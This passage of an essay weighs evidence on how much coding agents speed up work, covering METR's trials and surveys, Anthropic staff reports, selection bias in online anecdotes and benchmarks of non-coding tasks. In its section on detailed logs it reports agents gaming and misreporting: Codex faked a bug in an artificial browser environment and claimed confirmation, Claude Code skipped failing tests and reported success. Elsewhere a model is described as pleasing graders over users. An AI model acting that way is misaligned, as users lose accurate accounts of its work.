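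The size of the slowdown is uncertain, because the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. A re-analysis on LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, started from weak assumptions about the likely effect, put the probability of a slowdown at 67% and called the evidence inconclusive. It is more certain that the developers misjudged the effect, because they would have been wrong by 20 percentage points even if AI had made no difference.

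Domenic, who took part, has an explanation for the error. Domenic maintains jsdom, a project of over a million lines that imitates much of a web browser, and did nine tasks with AI and ten without. For Domenic, getting an agent to write repetitive tests was like a game, and more engaging than writing them by hand. But the agent ignored the project's style and got stuck on jobs as simple as sorting filenames. On the tasks without AI, Domenic wrote familiar code, and the screen recording helped prevent distraction.

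The tools were mostly the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown was measured with tools that are now outdated. The misjudgement matters more today because nearly all personal evidence about newer agents depends on the same kind of estimate.

### The trial that developers avoided

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR (2026) published these results:

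| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable. Many developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with an agent but 20 by hand.

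Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and an agent cuts five of them to nine hours each and the other five to two hours each. The agent saves 45% overall (55 hours instead of 100). If the developer withholds the five tasks on which the agent helps most, the measured saving will be only 10%. METR says that withholding seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, so the real bias is probably smaller than in this example. But METR still expects the true gain to be larger than the one it measured.

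METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably kept more people away. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Others said the quality of their finished work, such as how many tests they wrote, depended on whether they had AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR thinks AI was probably speeding these developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

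*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts that left out that caution and presented the result as new research proving an 18% productivity boost.

The refusals show that developers valued agents highly enough to turn down paid work to keep using them. This preference doesn't prove that agents had become much faster, because the developers in the first trial also thought that AI was helping while it slowed them down.

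One solution is to let every participant use AI. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't withhold a task, because METR chose it. However, the study covered only one easily measured task, and it didn't compare either model with working without AI.

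### Three times faster, but less than twice as valuable

In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, but the dashboard isn't important to the project. Luu gives the example of a commuter who drives 20,000 miles a year and could claim to have saved 6,000 hours compared with walking, even though nobody would have walked that far.

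Even the lower figures may be too high. In the first trial, developers believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.8), but it made them 0.84 times as fast (1 ÷ 1.19), so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents made the same error, a reported threefold speedup was actually twofold. There is no reason to assume the error stayed the same, but it is large enough to change the conclusion. METR's staff, who know the earlier findings best, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. That knowledge may have made them more accurate or too cautious.

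METR looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from only two of them, and was confident that both overstated the gain. Two others described agents doing things that METR found hard to believe, and two gave too little information to judge. The seventh did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The whole sample is also self-selected, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

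Session records avoid some of these problems. METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful parts of the work, and METR divided this by the time each person spent at the keyboard. The resulting ratio ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across the seven people.

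The researcher who did this calls the figures a soft upper bound, partly because people don't use Claude Code for everything. Someone who spends four hours coding with a fourfold gain and four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a 2.5-fold gain. People also use Claude Code for tasks they would otherwise skip. Such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time in a sample of eight pull requests from one staff member. And the judge's time estimates were usually longer than people's in the 34 sets of estimates METR compared. When several staff guessed their own gains for a few days, every guess was below the judge's figure. This suggests that people don't always overrate AI's help, though METR's staff may not be typical, since METR is known for finding that others overrate it.

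### Twelve times as productive at Anthropic

The largest self-reported gains come from Anthropic's own staff, and they have grown quickly. In November 2025, heavy users there reported a median productivity gain of 2x and a mean of over 3x, which wunan, a LessWrong user, suspected were inflated. The reported gain with Claude Mythos was 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted that figure too, and suggested that a third party should run the surveys. The Indian Express reports that by October 2026, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

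METR saw these answers during an 11-week review of Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR judged them very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into answering informal Slack polls and because a gain for one person isn't an equal gain for the whole company. METR itself estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

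The two figures could both be roughly right if staff were thinking mainly of the tasks they give to Claude. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and doesn't speed up the rest, 100 hours of work takes about 50. But if staff meant all their work, something else must be slowing the company down, or they are mistaken. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary that the interviews and surveys fit a doubling but are "challenging to interpret".

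The volume of code is also inconclusive. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that research output rose by far less than that because coding is only part of the job, but that the increase still implies coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. Kwa's calculation assumes a line of code is worth as much as before, and the rise in code per finished issue at the Harvard study's companies is a reason to doubt that.

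Outsiders can't resolve the question, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it's hard to tell exactly how much.

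Important decisions have nonetheless depended on such reports. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge how far its models could automate research. Most of its tests had become too easy for the models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

### Which stories reach readers

Most of us hear about coding agents from people who chose to post about them. Those people probably post more often about successes, because an agent that rebuilds a payments system makes a better story than one that stops after half an hour. If, hypothetically, people posted about 5% of successes and 0.5% of failures on hard tasks, a success would be ten times as likely to be posted as a failure.

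Suppose users give agents 10,000 tasks and share 5% of the successes and 0.5% of the failures online. If agents succeed at 20% of the tasks, the 2,000 successes lead to 100 posts and the 8,000 failures lead to 40, so 71% of the posts describe successes. If agents succeed at 60% of the tasks, there are 300 posts about successes and 20 about failures, so the share is 94%. An agent that fails at 80% of its tasks therefore looks fairly dependable to readers, and tripling its success rate raises the share of posts about successes only from 71% to 94%.

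A success story should change a reader's mind much less than a failure story. If the true success rate is 60% rather than 20%, a randomly chosen post is 1.3 times as likely to be a success story (0.94 ÷ 0.71). A reader who started out thinking the two rates equally likely should therefore raise the chance of the higher one from 50% to 57% after reading one success story. A failure story is 4.6 times as likely if the true rate is 20% rather than 60%, so it should lower that chance from 50% to 18%. It takes between five and six success stories to offset one failure story.

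Other posting rates give very different answers.

| Posting rates | Successes among posts if agents succeed 20% of the time | If they succeed 60% of the time | A success story favours 60% by | A failure story favours 20% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both | 20% | 60% | 3 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Successes 10 times as high | 71% | 94% | 1.3 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 |
| Successes 100 times as high | 96% | 99% | 1.03 to 1 | 5.8 to 1 |
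| Failures 10 times as high | 2% | 13% | 5.3 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

A success story is strong evidence in a forum where people mostly go to complain, where the bottom row applies, but almost no evidence when it comes from people selling courses on AI coding. Readers seldom know which row applies, and posting habits can change. If agents kept succeeding 20% of the time but posters moved from the second row to the third, the share of posts that are success stories would rise from 71% to 96%, and agents would seem to have improved enormously.

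An agent that becomes twice as popular will also get twice as many posts, so counting the posts (320 in one case and 140 in the other) doesn't solve the problem.

One confirmed success, such as the Bun port, is enough to refute the claim that no agent could port a large codebase to another language, however many failed attempts went unreported. Successes on many kinds of task can also indicate the breadth of an agent's abilities, but they can't show its reliability, because that also depends on how often it fails.

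### What a story leaves out

Even a truthful account usually lacks a comparison, because hardly anyone does the same job twice. The developer iximiuz, who runs the software company iximiuz Labs, wanted its service to store files on Google's cloud as well as on Cloudflare's. Agents failed for a day before a second approach worked in under an hour. By iximiuz's estimate, writing the code by hand would probably have taken a week, but someone who already knew Google's system could have finished in an hour with an agent's help. The agents therefore saved several days compared with writing the code by hand, but took most of a day longer than that more experienced person would have needed.

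Users can also easily leave their own contribution out of these accounts. When iximiuz wanted part of a web page to stay in view while the rest scrolled, Claude Code tried two designs, and both failed. Then iximiuz told it to use a composable, a piece of shared logic in the web framework Vue, and it finished in minutes. A report that Claude redesigned the dashboard in minutes would be true but would omit the years of experience behind that suggestion.

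Readers can't check whether private code works or how long it lasted. METR could check two of the extreme claims in its survey, and neither held up, which suggests that such checks matter.

Results also depend on the user. The seven METR colleagues used the same tool in the same month, but the largest time savings were more than eight times the smallest. The person with the largest savings ran more than two main agents at once on average, while nobody else averaged more than about one and a half. That person may be better at using agents, or may have had more work that agents could do in parallel.

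Most people who praise or condemn a new model have tried it on far fewer than 50 runs, and with so few, chance alone can produce a convincing story. Luu's colleagues recommended "caveman mode", which makes a model answer in clipped phrases to save tokens. Luu tested it on a task that involved speeding up some code. After two runs with it and two without, the average cost was $12.45 with it and $40.38 without it. After 50 runs each, the averages were $17.97 and $24.21. On two other tasks, the mode gave worse results. On the first task, the typical difference between two runs of the same model was also larger than the gap between the average scores of the best and worst set-ups Luu tried.

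Models and harnesses also change before anyone can test such advice properly. Luu's agents used to break the rules in the project's instruction file, so Luu added a line telling them to reread the file after each compaction. Violations seemed to fall from one every few days of agent work to about one every hundred days. Later the line no longer seemed necessary. Luu can't tell whether the AI companies built the same trick into their products or it never worked.

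Finally, some stories are advertisements. A sponsor can bias the stories without making anyone lie, by paying people who already like the product or giving them early access to a new model. People who aren't impressed can stay silent, which lowers the posting rate for failures. Free use can have a similar effect, though not always. OpenAI gave Luu's employer and many other companies months of free tokens, but most of Luu's colleagues kept using Claude.

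### When anecdotes came first

In late 2025 many programmers reported that agents had suddenly become much better. Karpathy went from writing about 80% of his code by hand or with autocomplete in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December. Willison thought the newest models had become able to handle much harder coding problems. iximiuz, who was tired of exaggerated claims about AI, in one month added at least 50,000 lines to a codebase of about 100,000, and said such productivity had been unimaginable even in mid-2025. Luu began to use agents heavily about the same time.

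These reports are better evidence than the same number of isolated success stories, because each person compared agents with the ones they had used a few months earlier. Someone who boasts about successes in November probably does so in June too, so a change in what they report is more likely to come from the agents. The reports weren't fully independent, since programmers read one another's posts and excitement spreads. But the developers who avoided METR's trial were changing how they worked, whether or not they posted about it. Models also improved on fixed tests. GPT-5, released in August, had a time horizon of a little over two hours, while Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had one of nearly five hours.

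Anecdotes correctly showed a large change within weeks, when METR's trial couldn't measure it. They were much less useful for judging how capable the new agents were, because agents that go from useless to helpful on a developer's hardest tasks will seem transformed to that developer, even if they still fail at half of those tasks.

Users also noticed a decline in Claude that Anthropic later admitted its own evaluations had missed. In August and early September 2025, many people complained that Claude had become worse. In a September postmortem, Anthropic confirmed that three infrastructure bugs had degraded some responses. One bug sent requests to servers set up for a different context window, and about 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted.

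A wave of complaints that a model has got worse can be wrong. Results vary so much from run to run that some users will have a bad week with an unchanged model and conclude that somebody has made it worse. Users can also imagine an improvement. Max Bittker, whose start-up builds training environments for AI, told Luu how easy it is to be amazed by a new model and then discover that you were still using the old one. A complaint is more convincing when many users describe the same specific fault and say when it began.

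### What detailed logs reveal

A long, candid log can show how an agent fails, which a success rate can't. In 2025 Luu asked Codex which commit, within a range of dates, had introduced a bug in a user interface. Codex named a commit from outside the range, then one or two that were obviously unrelated to the bug, then a plausible one that it reported confirming with a test. Luu asked for a video, which showed the feature working before the commit and broken after it. Something still felt wrong, so Luu checked by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment that faked the bug.

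An automatic check might well have accepted that evidence. This was a single failure by an old model, so we can't infer from it how common such fabrication is. It does show that an agent's demonstration isn't independent proof that its work is right, which matters for any story that relies on such a demonstration.

The experience made Luu use agents more. Luu has found almost every data analysis by an agent to be badly wrong, including one that had a single task using 514% of the available resources. But with corrections, work that used to take weeks takes hours. Luu also used agents to build a program that plays the board game Azul, with no background in machine learning. The program reached superhuman strength after about five hours of Luu's time, and after about 20 it was far stronger than any other Azul program available. When Luu let later agents choose their own approach to game programs,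 they proposed the same bad ideas as the earlier ones. Claude Fable was the first that could work effectively in a loop by itself, and only after 15 to 20 corrections. These agents were skilled, but they depended on someone else to notice when their whole approach was wrong.

The log by iximiuz is useful because it describes specific failures on a working product. In one task, Claude Code had to add a feature that let authors edit their profiles. It wrote about 2,000 lines that worked but contained a security hole. It also couldn't enforce unique nicknames because some existing records had empty names, so it skipped the relevant tests and reported success. When iximiuz sent it one long list of problems to correct, it fixed almost none of them properly. It did very well when given the same problems one at a time with explicit instructions. The feature took two days, compared with perhaps a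 week by hand.

The Google storage task is harder to explain by how easily the work could be checked. It was small and precisely defined, and a fast set of tests could show whether the code worked, yet Claude Code gave up twice and Codex failed as well. ChatGPT agreed that the necessary encryption was impossible. The next day iximiuz had Claude Code build a version without encryption, then asked it to add the encryption, which took only a few small changes. The earlier failures therefore didn't mean that the task was beyond Claude Code, which evidently had the knowledge it needed but hadn't divided the problem up that way on its own.

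Domenic's log records a model failing on a new feature. In spring 2025, while working on jsdom, Domenic asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to implement a recent addition to the web's styling rules. Older rules of this kind each have a numbered constant and new ones don't, but Gemini invented one with the value 16 and kept replying that some broader standard required it. It was following a pattern from its training data rather than the official specification. Less than a year later, Cursor's agents built much of a working browser with the web standards to consult, so this weakness has probably shrunk.

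All three developers knew enough to notice that something had gone wrong. Someone with less experience might have accepted the faked video or the skipped tests and posted that the agent had succeeded.

### What makes a report informative

Personal experience is most informative when users choose the tasks before seeing the results. The engineer at the accounting company could give the next 20 bug reports to the same agent and publish all 20 outcomes. Failures would then be as likely to be published as successes.

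The log should give the version of the model and harness, the exact request, and every intervention. It should also record whether each intervention supplied a fact that nobody could have found in the code, such as the tax authority's need for UTC, or an idea that a good engineer would have had unaided. The engineer should count the time spent explaining, reviewing and repairing, which is easy to forget when the agent's part took ten minutes. A maintainer who doesn't know how much help the agent had could judge the results, then check three months later to see what has broken. If the company is unwilling to do half the work without an agent, it can randomly assign the reports to two agents, as METR did in its pilot.

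A log like this would still describe only one codebase, but it would be better evidence of generality if some of the reports involved unfamiliar code or had no tests. It doesn't need to be long to provide strong evidence. If the agent succeeds at 12 of the 20 tasks, that result is about 2,000 times as likely under a 60% success rate as under a 20% one (3¹² ÷ 2⁸). With the posting rates in the first example, matching that strength of evidence would take 28 randomly chosen posts, all success stories.

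## Whether skill at coding carries over to other work

Even a careful log of 20 bug reports is evidence only about software. A claim that coding agents are general also needs evidence that they do well at other work, such as planning a budget or reading a contract. People in many occupations have tried them on such work, but far fewer have measured the results.

### Lawyers and recruiters who use Codex

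By June 2026 Codex was the main AI tool in every department at OpenAI, including Legal and Recruiting, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). Until August 2025 it had accounted for less than a tenth of the average employee's tokens. Engineers moved most of their use to Codex by December, and lawyers, recruiters and finance staff followed around April. Outside the company, the number of weekly users who weren't developers rose 137-fold among people with individual accounts and 189-fold among organizations that use Codex between August 2025 and early June 2026.

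These figures show how many kinds of work people attempt with a coding agent. Lawyers kept using Codex, which suggests that it helps them, but the figures don't measure how often it succeeds. Someone who asks it to review a lease counts as a user even if the review misses a clause that lets the landlord double the rent. The multiples are large partly because so few non-developers used Codex at first. Inside OpenAI, where more of them had already tried it, the number of non-developer users rose only 12-fold.

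OpenAI reports that Codex writes over 85% of the output tokens that a typical lawyer or recruiter on its staff gets from its AI tools. But token counts overstate an agent's share of the work, because an agent writes much more per request than a chatbot. Suppose a lawyer asks ChatGPT 20 questions, each with a 500-token answer, and gives Codex one job on which it writes 60,000 tokens. Codex then accounts for 86% of the tokens but only one of the 21 requests.

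Much of this work is still coding. More than a quarter of what OpenAI's business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. Knowledge work was the largest category in departments such as finance and marketing, but an agent can do much of that work by writing a program. If the accounting company's finance manager wants to match 3,000 bank payments to invoices, the agent can write a script, which the manager may never look at, to compare amounts and dates, list the 40 payments it couldn't match, and check that the totals agree.

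An agent that does bookkeeping by writing code doesn't need its coding skill to carry over to bookkeeping. This makes programming far more useful than chess, since so much office work consists of files and numbers. But a script can't decide to leave a late-paying customer alone because she is about to sign a larger contract. The growth in use among non-developers is therefore compatible with the view that agents are good mainly at code and at jobs they can convert into code.

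### Errands, freelance projects and games

The ShellBench benchmark measures agents' success at everyday tasks. Researchers from several organizations, including the OpenClaw Foundation and the University of California, Berkeley, based it on more than 10 million anonymized interactions with agents. Each agent works through emails, calendars, receipts and chats, some of which are out of date or phishing attempts. The leading agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of their attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. GPT-6 Astra did best, but it succeeded in all three identical runs for fewer than half of the tasks.

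On one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of attempts. On another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of attempts. About 10% of the attempts that produced broadly the right result still broke a safety requirement. As with the question of whether to change last year's invoice reports, a competent person would see a constraint that the request didn't mention. But busy people make these mistakes too, so the failure rates would be more informative alongside a human score.

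ShellBench also ran models in five harnesses, which tests some supporters' expectation that a better harness would remove most failures. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in a harness called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Claude Code. The choice of model generally mattered more than the harness, but UA.News reports that the harness made a bigger difference for stronger models. Muse Wonder Full's 18-point gain supports the argument that agents often fail for lack of the right tools, but a score of 56% still leaves many failures.

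The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses harder and longer work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video production, product design and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. Agents could run in their developers' own harnesses. The best agent in the first round, the commercial agent Manus, met the standard on 2.5% of the projects. Those agents are now more than a year old, so this result is a poor guide to what current agents can do.

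It does show how far coding was ahead of other work at the time. The median project had taken a freelancer about 11.5 hours. GPT-5, then one of the leading models, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's mostly technical tasks. A model with that horizon should succeed at about 20% of software tasks that take 11.5 hours, assuming the slope of 0.6 used earlier for METR's curve, which is eight times the rate on the freelance projects. Part of the difference comes from stricter grading, since a client's standard is closer to a maintainer's than to an automatic test. Many of the projects also required the agent to produce drawings, video or sound, which programmers rarely have to do.

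Poor vision could explain a lot of the gap, since agents receive code as text. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that models had fairly similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use, where they work from what is on a screen. METR attributes this partly to weak perception. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

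Such a gap can amount to a delay of only a few years, though. METR found similar exponential growth in the other fields it examined, and if two horizons double at the same rate, the shorter one stays behind by a fixed time. A factor of 40 is 5.3 doublings and a factor of 100 is 6.6. Visual computer use would therefore be 19 to 24 months behind software at METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, or three to four years behind at one doubling every seven months. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so some fields may be much further behind.

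Developers have also been training models for the other fields, so parallel growth doesn't prove that skill is spreading from software. Human pay is also an unreliable guide to which jobs models will be able to do next. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI observed no relationship between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. In its note, METR calls this unexplained.

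On the ARC-AGI-3 games, which test how efficiently a system learns new rules, GPT-5.6-sol averaged 13.3% by itself and 85.1% inside a custom harness. The scoring squares the ratio of human to AI actions, so a low score can make performance look worse than it was. A model that finished every level would score 13.3% if it took 2.7 times as many actions as a human on each one (1 ÷ √0.133), and 85.1% if it took 1.08 times as many. A real average probably mixes levels the model played well with levels it never finished.

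The score of 85.1% shows that the model could play unfamiliar games almost as efficiently as people once engineers had given it a suitable way to record and use what it had learned. This supports the view that missing memory and tools cause most failures. But the 25 games are public, so developers could have practised on them or on similar games. We therefore can't tell from the score whether practice at coding contributed to it.

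### When people have to judge the result

People who think coding is a special case predict that agents' performance will drop most on work that no program can check. The two judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update, designing evaluations of AI systems and grading philosophical arguments, are relevant both to that prediction and to automating AI research.

Newsroom America, summarizing a story in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These findings are hard to reconcile, but they can both be true if the bar marks a competent proposal and usefulness is a higher standard.

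That standard is demanding. METR's staff design evaluations for a living, and most well-educated adults would probably fail to produce one that the staff found useful. So the result is evidence against the idea that agents can take over a research group's work, but it doesn't show that they are less capable than ordinary people. The philosophical arguments are better evidence for that comparison because people were better than the models at grading them.

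Judgement tasks are also hard to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of the update. Two researchers may disagree about whether a proposed evaluation is good, whereas a test suite returns the same result every time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI agents, welcomed the more creative tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

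Users' complaints about a recent model support this. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. Mowshowitz thinks it is good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the person meant, and reports that most of the feedback on the model was negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had more to do to make the new models nice to work with. These are impressions from people who chose to comment, but we would expect a habit of pleasing graders if training rewards whatever the grader checks.

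Agents don't always do better at coding than at other work. In OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, they succeeded far more often at communication than at writing serving code. But comparisons between fields are fair only when the tasks are about equally difficult, and nobody has a good way to compare how hard it is to write a message and a program.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that models can do original work outside ordinary programming. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, it was originally 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

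Claude can't have remembered the proof, because none existed before. The proof is therefore much better evidence that Claude can produce something new than the C compiler, whose design Claude could have learned from GCC and LLVM. It is also strong evidence against Chollet's claim that models can recombine what they know very little when they face something new. It is weaker evidence of autonomy, since Claude worked with a mathematician.

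But mathematics, like software, lets a machine check the answer, which is the similarity that matters most to sceptics. Lean accepts or rejects each proof, so a model can practise and get a reliable score every time, and writing a Lean proof is a form of programming. Someone who believes that agents excel only where such checks exist would have expected mathematics to be next. The proofs of 2026 therefore show that the ability extends across at least two checkable fields and can exceed anything people have managed in them, but they don't show that it extends to fields without such checks.

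Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it is concise, so it accepts 17.4 million lines as readily as 76,000, much as a test suite accepts clumsy code. Claude could then work on shortening the proof because length is also easy to measure. No program scores how well a proof explains to mathematicians why the hypothesis is true. *AI #196* also calls AI models remarkably bad at writing. That is one reader's opinion, but it fits the checkability argument, which predicts that the same family of models will be worse at prose than at proofs because prose has no equivalent of Lean.

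### What it means that scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, much as people who are good at one kind of mental test tend to be good at the rest. Supporters can take this as a sign that coding skill is part of a general ability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this pattern to put many tests on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain why that is worth doing. A single benchmark covers only a narrow range, so a bad model and a terrible one may both score zero on it. Their method combines benchmarks of different difficulty by assuming that each score depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

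score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here, a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If a is 0.1, a model with a capability (C) of 150 should score 50% on a benchmark with a difficulty (D) of 150 and 88% on one with a difficulty of 130. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Two models that took different tests can then be compared through other models that took both.

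The index can't show that ability is general, because its method gives each model only one number. A model that was excellent at coding and very poor at office work would get a middling score. To test whether one number is enough, researchers can make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then apply principal component analysis. This finds the weighted mix of benchmarks that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second mix that accounts for the most of what remains.

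When Epoch AI did this in 2025, it found one large general factor and a smaller one. Models high on the large factor tended to do better on nearly every benchmark, so the best single predictor of a model's performance on one benchmark was its performance on the others. The smaller factor captured a consistent difference between models of similar overall strength. Some, many of them Anthropic's, were relatively good at agentic tasks, and others were relatively good at vision and mathematics.

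It would be a mistake to conclude that practice at coding improves the other skills. Consider three invented models from the same developer.

| Model | Coding tasks solved | Office tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20% | 15% |
| 2025 | 40% | 35% |
| 2026 | 60% | 55% |

Every rise in the coding score comes with a rise in the office-work score, but this doesn't show that coding practice improved office work. If the developer gave each new model more computing power and more text, and also trained it separately on programming and on office work, the office scores might have been the same without any coding practice.

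The factors also describe only the tests in the table. A benchmark that every model fails adds nothing, because the scores don't vary, and work without a benchmark is left out. A large general factor is therefore weaker evidence of generality in models than in people, who also have a long record outside the tests.

Changes in the pace of progress are a little more informative. If skill at coding carried over easily, faster progress in coding should soon lead to faster progress in other work. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI capability, but all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, which AI companies have deliberately targeted. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Progress hadn't accelerated on WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems without external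 tools. Since this is also a programming test, practice may have helped mainly in set-ups like those the models trained in. However, the analysis could easily have missed a change because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Claude Mythos rose sharply on METR's graph, which covers only software tasks, but was close to the existing trend on Epoch's broader index. If the jump in coding was real, most of the gain stayed within coding, since it barely showed on the broader index. The size of the jump is uncertain, however, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Marcus's own test of more general ability is whether a model can watch a new two-hour film and discuss its main plot points sensibly.

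### Training on one subject and testing on another

To separate causes that correlations can't distinguish, researchers train one model further on a single subject and test how its other skills change. The transfer ratio introduced earlier is the gain in those other skills divided by the gain in the practised subject, so it measures how much carried over.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether skill at mathematics carries over to other work. They first examined more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning, and found that most that had improved at mathematics hadn't improved much elsewhere. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, using two methods. Copies that learned by imitating worked solutions often got worse at other things, while those trained by reinforcement learning improved in other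 subjects as well.

This supports the view that coding skill carries over to other work, because coding agents also train on codebases through reinforcement learning. One possible explanation is that imitation requires a model to adopt someone else's style, while learning from its own attempts changes it less and mostly strengthens behaviours it already has, some of which are useful in any subject. But the researchers measured transfer with other benchmarks, such as science questions and planning exercises, which are very different from a month's work in an accounts department.

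How far the gains spread seems to depend on what the model already knows. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on six kinds of checkable problem. The models got better at mathematics, code and science even when they trained on a different subject, but they improved substantially at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when they trained on those directly. The researchers attribute this difference to pre-training, which includes much more mathematics, code and science than the other three, so training on a different subject can bring out abilities the model already has but can't create new ones.

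If the same holds for office work, coding practice should help agents most with jobs that people have written about at length, such as drafting a standard contract, and least with jobs that leave little public text, such as deciding which of two departments gets the last place in a budget. That would explain the uneven results that users report. Both sides would then be partly right, since coding skill would carry over to some office work without further training, but not to all of it.

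Both experiments used models far smaller than the ones in Claude Code or Codex, and neither tested long jobs. Larger models may carry more of their coding skill over to other work, as Amodei's remarks about generalization suggest. AI companies could test this because they keep versions of their models from different stages of training. They could run the last version before the software exercises and the first version after them on ShellBench or the Remote Labor Index, using the same harness. If the later version did better at software but no better at these other tasks, agents' success at office work would have to come from something other than the software exercises.
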